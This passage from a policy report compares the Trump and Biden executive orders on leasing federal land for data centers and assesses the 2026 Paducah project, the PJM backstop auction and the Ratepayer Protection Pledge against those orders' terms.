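The July 2025 order does not name the National Energy Dominance Council, and there seems to be no public account of the council's staff drafting it. By contrast, the council's former power director said publicly that his team had prepared the nuclear orders of May 2025.

There are some indirect links, though none shows who wrote the July 2025 order. The *AI Action Plan* counts the council's creation among Trump's energy achievements, according to FedScoop. When the Energy Department announced its four sites, it cited one of the May nuclear orders along with the July order. Burgum and Wright, the council's chair and vice chair, are two of the four secretaries who can designate qualifying projects. They hold that power as heads of their departments, but it gives them a direct way to help projects they favor.

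### How large a change was it?

The White House justified revoking the Biden order by saying it would have burdened data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The claim appears in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a White House fact sheet on the July 2025 order. DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) refers to programs meant to widen opportunity for underrepresented groups.

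The climate part of the charge is fair. Besides the clean-power condition, Biden ordered draft rules for reporting the greenhouse gases emitted in making data centers' materials and equipment. He also wanted a voluntary campaign to make data center buildings more efficient.

The DEI part of the White House's claim has little support in the order's Federal Register text, where "diversity" refers to geology, "inclusion" to suitable terrain, and "equity" to a branch of law. The White House may have had in mind the order's terms on tribal consultation, small firms and the health of nearby communities, but none of them sets a requirement based on race or sex. Biden also told the secretaries to consider labor standards from a separate order of September 2024. Those standards could have introduced a DEI requirement, but it would have been only one factor in choosing winners.

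Some critics think Trump should have kept the community terms. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation (2025) argued that under the July 2025 order, people near new data centers and power plants could face more pollution without sharing in the benefits. Biden had told the secretaries to favor sites where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average, and to weigh each bidder's plans for protecting public health, but Trump's order has no equivalent instructions.

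Soon after Trump took office, Will LaRivee of the Atlantic Council argued for keeping the Biden order. His main argument was that it tied new data centers to new power plants, without which households would have to compete with data centers for limited electricity. He also thought the order fitted Trump's record, since Trump's 2019 order on AI had similar aims and Wright had praised geothermal energy. LaRivee expected Trump to weaken the parts on AI safety and clean energy. Trump did remove those parts, but he did so by revoking the whole order.

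Just Security, however, had argued that Biden's many requirements could favor the largest technology companies and put off private investors. No company bid under the Biden order, so neither side's prediction was tested, and nobody knows whether developers would have accepted the terms in return for land and faster permits.

Law firms disagreed about how much had changed. Perkins Coie found the April request "largely consistent" with the Biden order apart from clean energy. That is right about the land and the target dates but understates the difference, because the request also left out model evaluations, required security standards and a duty to buy American chips. However, it was only a request for information, and the department could have added such terms when it invited bids.

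Leasing federal land for data centers was already the core of Biden's plan, as the table shows, and the July 2025 order changed the terms. Nelson Mullins, by contrast, called the order's policy on federal land "a significant policy shift from the previous administration". Biden offered a few sites in exchange for clean power, security and a share of the computing. Trump offers land, faster permits and possibly money to a much larger group of projects, without requiring any of those three things in return.

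## The projects and the electricity deal that followed in 2026

No company leased a federal site under the Biden order, so nobody can know what its leases would have produced. The nearest substitute is to check the data centers that the Trump administration announced for federal land in 2026 against the order's terms. The project at Paducah, Kentucky, is the best test because its developers have published plans for its power supply.

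### Paducah against Biden's terms

The Paducah plant enriched uranium for decades and shut down in 2013. In November 2025 the Energy Department invited companies to propose data centers there, and on July 29, 2026, it announced that it had chosen Brookfield, an investment firm, to build and run a campus that would draw up to 1.8 GW. NextEra Energy, a large power company also chosen, would supply the campus with 2 GW of new gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and completion in 2031. At full load all year, the campus would use about 15.8 terawatt-hours, or 9 percent of what all US data centers used in 2023.

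| Biden's lease term | Paducah plan | Would it have passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean power | Gas, with no carbon capture announced | No |
| New generation | New gas plant, possibly years after the data center opens | Not at first |
| Capacity value | Gas plant and batteries can both help at peak times | Yes, once the gas plant runs |
| Hourly matching | Gas can run in every hour, but it is not clean | No |
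| Deliverability | Power plants at or near the campus | Yes |
| Developer pays | Companies promise to cover new power and infrastructure | Probably |
| Construction starts by January 1, 2026 | Developers chosen in July 2026 | No |
| Full operation by the end of 2027 | 2031 or 2032 | No |

The gas plant could have met Biden's definition with carbon capture. But neither the department's announcement of the project nor the companies' joint release, Brookfield's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus*, mentions it. NextEra Energy Resources' *Frequently Asked Questions* allows for "additional advanced energy technologies in the future" but does not name any. At roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, a gas plant supplying the full campus would emit about 6.3 million tonnes a year, or about 630,000 with the 90 percent capture that Biden required.

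The companies describe the gas plant and batteries together as 4.6 GW of "dedicated generation resources", but batteries only store electricity generated elsewhere. The batteries would count as clean under Biden's definition only if clean plants charged them. Their storage capacity is hard to judge because the developers give their power but not how long they can sustain it. If they last four hours, which is common in the United States, they would hold 10,400 MWh. On the same assumptions as the earlier example, running the campus on solar power alone would require about 28,800 MWh of storage and 5,400 MW of panels.

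Timing is a second problem with the power supply. The data center and batteries could start as early as 2028, but the gas plant not until 2032 at the earliest, according to a fact sheet from the Paducah American Energy Hub (2026), the developers' name for the project. The companies promise that NextEra will add generation in stages to meet the campus's growing needs. It is hard to see how it could do so unless part of the gas plant opens early or the campus stays small until 2032. Otherwise, the campus would run for up to four years on electricity from existing plants, which Biden's clause did not allow.

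Big Rivers Electric, the cooperative that would sell the campus its wholesale power, has a total capacity of 1,114 MW, which its existing members already rely on, so it would probably have to buy power for the campus from the regional market. It plans to do that for another Kentucky data center, according to the energy plan that the developer, TeraWulf, submitted to state regulators.

Paducah comes much closer to what Biden wanted on the question of who pays. The developers say the data center will cover the cost of its new infrastructure and power. NextEra would also upgrade existing transmission lines. Arnold (2026), writing for Kentucky's electric cooperatives, describes how they use contracts, separate rates, financial security and review by regulators to keep other customers from paying a large customer's costs. The Kentucky Public Service Commission still has to approve the power agreement.

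Even a well-written contract might not cover every cost. If Big Rivers buys hundreds of megawatts on the regional market before the gas plant opens, the extra demand could raise prices for other buyers, and no contract at Paducah would compensate them. The developers argue that the project will eventually lower prices because it will generate more electricity than it uses. But the planned surplus is only about 200 MW when the campus runs at full load, and it will not be available until the gas plant opens.

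Biden also wanted developers to pay for the government's environmental reviews. At Paducah, some residents doubt that the reviews will be adequate. The site has been on the federal Superfund list of contaminated places since 1994, and the department expects the cleanup to last until 2065. Niemeyer (2026) reported in *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah’s former nuclear plant* that a local group wants an independent study covering both the data center and two uranium-enrichment projects planned nearby. Paducah's mayor said he thought such a study was unlikely because the federal government controls the site.

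The missed deadlines are weaker evidence about Trump's approach than they appear in the table. The department asked for offers about eight months later than Biden had planned, but starting on time would not have closed a gap of four years or more. Paducah's developers expect to need about six years from the request for offers to a finished campus, while Biden allowed 33 months. A smaller data center might have met his deadline of the end of 2027, but that date looks unrealistic under either president for one of this size powered by new plants.

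The companies designed the Paducah project for an administration that did not require clean power and was slowing wind and solar permits, so its failure to meet Biden's clean power requirement doesn't show that his terms would have driven them away. NextEra also builds renewable plants, and Biden would have let the data center buy power from new clean plants elsewhere on the grid. Under his terms, the same companies might have offered a different and perhaps more expensive mix of power sources, or they might have built on private land instead.

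### Portsmouth, Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho

The largest of the other projects is at Portsmouth, another former uranium plant, in Ohio, which was on the department's April 2025 list of possible sites but did not make the final four. The department announced the project in March 2026, and the Associated Press called it similar to Paducah's in *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (carried by ABC News, 2026). The combined data center and power campus would be nearly 10 GW, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NextEra, Brookfield plan US$100 billion data centre at U.S. uranium site* (2026). That is more than five times the size of Paducah's.

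In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum for an AI project at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The two are negotiating a lease for a 1 GW data center with 2 GW of generation on site. It would run first on gas and later on advanced nuclear reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The reactors could satisfy Biden's clause, but he required the clean supply by the time the data center was running, so the project would not comply when it opened unless the gas plant captured its carbon or Amentum bought clean power elsewhere.

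The department asked for proposals for two parcels at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in October 2025 and received some by the December 1 deadline. By August 2026 it was turning them down, at least for now, to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A department spokesman gave no other reason and said the department had not ruled out future data centers at Oak Ridge. Idaho National Laboratory invited proposals in September 2025, but it is unclear whether the department has chosen a developer there.

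None of these projects had a signed lease when it was announced. Brookfield and NextEra still had to negotiate final contracts when they announced the Paducah project, and in late August the department was still working to complete the Paducah and Portsmouth leases. It is unclear whether the department has signed either lease since, so some terms could still change, including who pays which costs.

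### The January agreement on the PJM grid

The Energy Department, not the council, chose the developers for the department's sites. The council's most direct act on data centers concerned the grid run by PJM Interconnection, which serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. Demand from data centers has grown faster than supply, so prices in these capacity auctions have risen sharply, and PJM has still not secured as much capacity as it wants.

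On January 15, 2026, Burgum and Wright, who lead the council, signed a Statement of Principles with the governors of all 13 states. The National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* sets out what they asked PJM to do:

- hold an emergency "backstop" auction by September 2026, with prices guaranteed for 15 years to the new plants that win;
- direct the cost toward data centers that have neither secured their own supply nor agreed to cut their use when power is scarce;
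- extend the existing limits on capacity prices to the next two regular auctions;
- count a planned data center in demand forecasts only if its developer has made a firm commitment, such as a signed contract or collateral;
- finish the studies that new power plants need before they can connect within 150 days.

The 15-year guarantee matters because PJM's regular auctions set a price for one year at a time. A company that borrows money to build a gas plant has to repay it over many years, and it can borrow more cheaply if it knows what it will earn in those years.

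PJM can charge only the utilities and other companies that buy power for customers. State law determines how those companies divide the charge among data centers, households and everyone else, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *US Data Center Demand* (2026). The governors therefore agreed to use their powers over state regulators to protect households. If a state did not follow through, a utility could spread the cost of a data center's supply over all its customers.

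The Trump administration presented the agreement as a way to build more than $15 billion of "reliable baseload" plants. The Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) counts coal, gas and nuclear power as baseload and blames PJM's problems partly on a preference for wind and solar. But the principles, as the governors' association lists them, do not restrict the auction to particular fuels or include anything like Biden's clean-power condition.

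The principles were non-binding. The council cannot give PJM orders, and PJM needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, to change its market rules. The council deserves less credit than Burgum gave it when he said, in the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026), that it had "come up with a solution". The governors had been working together on PJM since June 2025, and PJM was already consulting on how to handle data centers. PJM's board ordered work on a backstop auction the day after the signing. The agreement probably added pressure and set a date, but PJM might well have held such an auction anyway.

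PJM missed the date. It had filed a plan with FERC by early August and warned that success depended on states protecting their retail customers, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026). PJM planned to start taking offers on September 30, but on September 29 FERC accepted much of the plan and suspended it for five months, largely over how to divide the costs. PJM then postponed the auction. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) described the decision as only a partial approval.

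PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes the revised plan PJM filed on October 29. Bidding would open on March 1, 2027, and PJM would post the results on May 10. Each area's share of the cost would depend on how much its large customers' demand grows between the summer of 2026 and the year that begins in mid-2028. PJM would buy less if data centers first sign their own contracts with new plants.

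PJM was about 6,800 MW short in its auction for 2028–29, and it proposes to pay an average of at most $555 per megawatt per day. Buying the whole shortfall at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. The 1,000 MW data center in the earlier example would owe about $200 million a year if it had to pay for its full demand. If its utility instead divided that bill among a million households, each would pay about $200 a year.

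FERC has also blocked most of a related plan, which would have let PJM cut power to large new customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The threat of being cut off would have given data centers a strong reason to bring their own supply. Without that threat, more depends on the backstop charges and on the states.

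### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power generation for their data centers and to pay for the lines and other equipment needed to deliver it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). TechInformed reported that they also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, to pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity, and to work with grid operators so that their backup generators can help in emergencies.

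The promise to pay for unused power addresses the risk that a utility builds a plant and a power line for a data center that opens late, uses less power than planned or never opens. Without the promise, the utility's other customers could have to pay for the plant and line.

Under the pledge, the generation has to be "new or otherwise additive", as quoted by the American Public Power Association. That is close to Biden's requirement for new plants but perhaps a little looser, since "additive" could cover a restarted reactor or an expanded plant. The signers do not have to use clean power, however. The Energy Department called Paducah consistent with the pledge even though the companies had announced only gas and batteries. There could also be a gap of up to four years before the gas plant opens, which suggests that the department does not read the pledge as requiring new supply from the first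 day.

The pledge is voluntary. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes it as an agreement brokered by the White House, not a regulation. According to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), one speaker at the signing said the companies were "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people". That accountability is political, and a household whose bill rises has no obvious way to enforce the pledge in court.

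Other bodies could make parts of the pledge binding. A state commission can write its terms into a data center's electricity rates, as Kentucky's could at Paducah, and the Energy Department can put them into leases for its own land. FERC can approve market rules that have a similar effect. In October the department backed FERC's call for PJM to revise its cost rules and said the call was consistent with the pledge (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

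### Three ways to make data centers pay

Trump's officials now say, as Biden did, that data centers should pay for their own power and grid connections, an idea the July 2025 order left out. They have tried to achieve this over a much wider area than he did, but with weaker tools.

| | Biden order | PJM principles | Ratepayer Protection Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers covered | Those on leased federal sites | Those on PJM's grid without their own supply | Those of the seven signers |
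| Power costs | Developer procures its own new supply | Charges for backstop plants, passed on under state law | Company builds, brings or buys its own supply |
| Grid costs | Developer pays, including for new transmission | Not the main subject | Company pays |
| Clean power | Required, hour by hour | Not required | Not required |
| Legal force | Binding once in a signed lease | None until FERC and the states act | None by itself |

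Biden's rule would have been the easiest to enforce because the government would have been the landlord, and a developer who broke the lease could have lost the site. But the rule would have reached only a handful of data centers, and most companies build on private land. A household in Virginia or Ohio would have gained little from a strict lease at a distant federal site while data centers on private land drove up prices on its grid.

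The PJM plan and the pledge address those ordinary data centers, but each has gaps. The auction covers one region and will have no results until May 2027, even on PJM's new schedule. Paducah is outside that region because Big Rivers buys from a neighboring market. The pledge applies nationwide but binds only its signers, which do not include Brookfield and NextEra. Their promise to follow it at Paducah will have legal force only as far as the lease and the power agreement include it.
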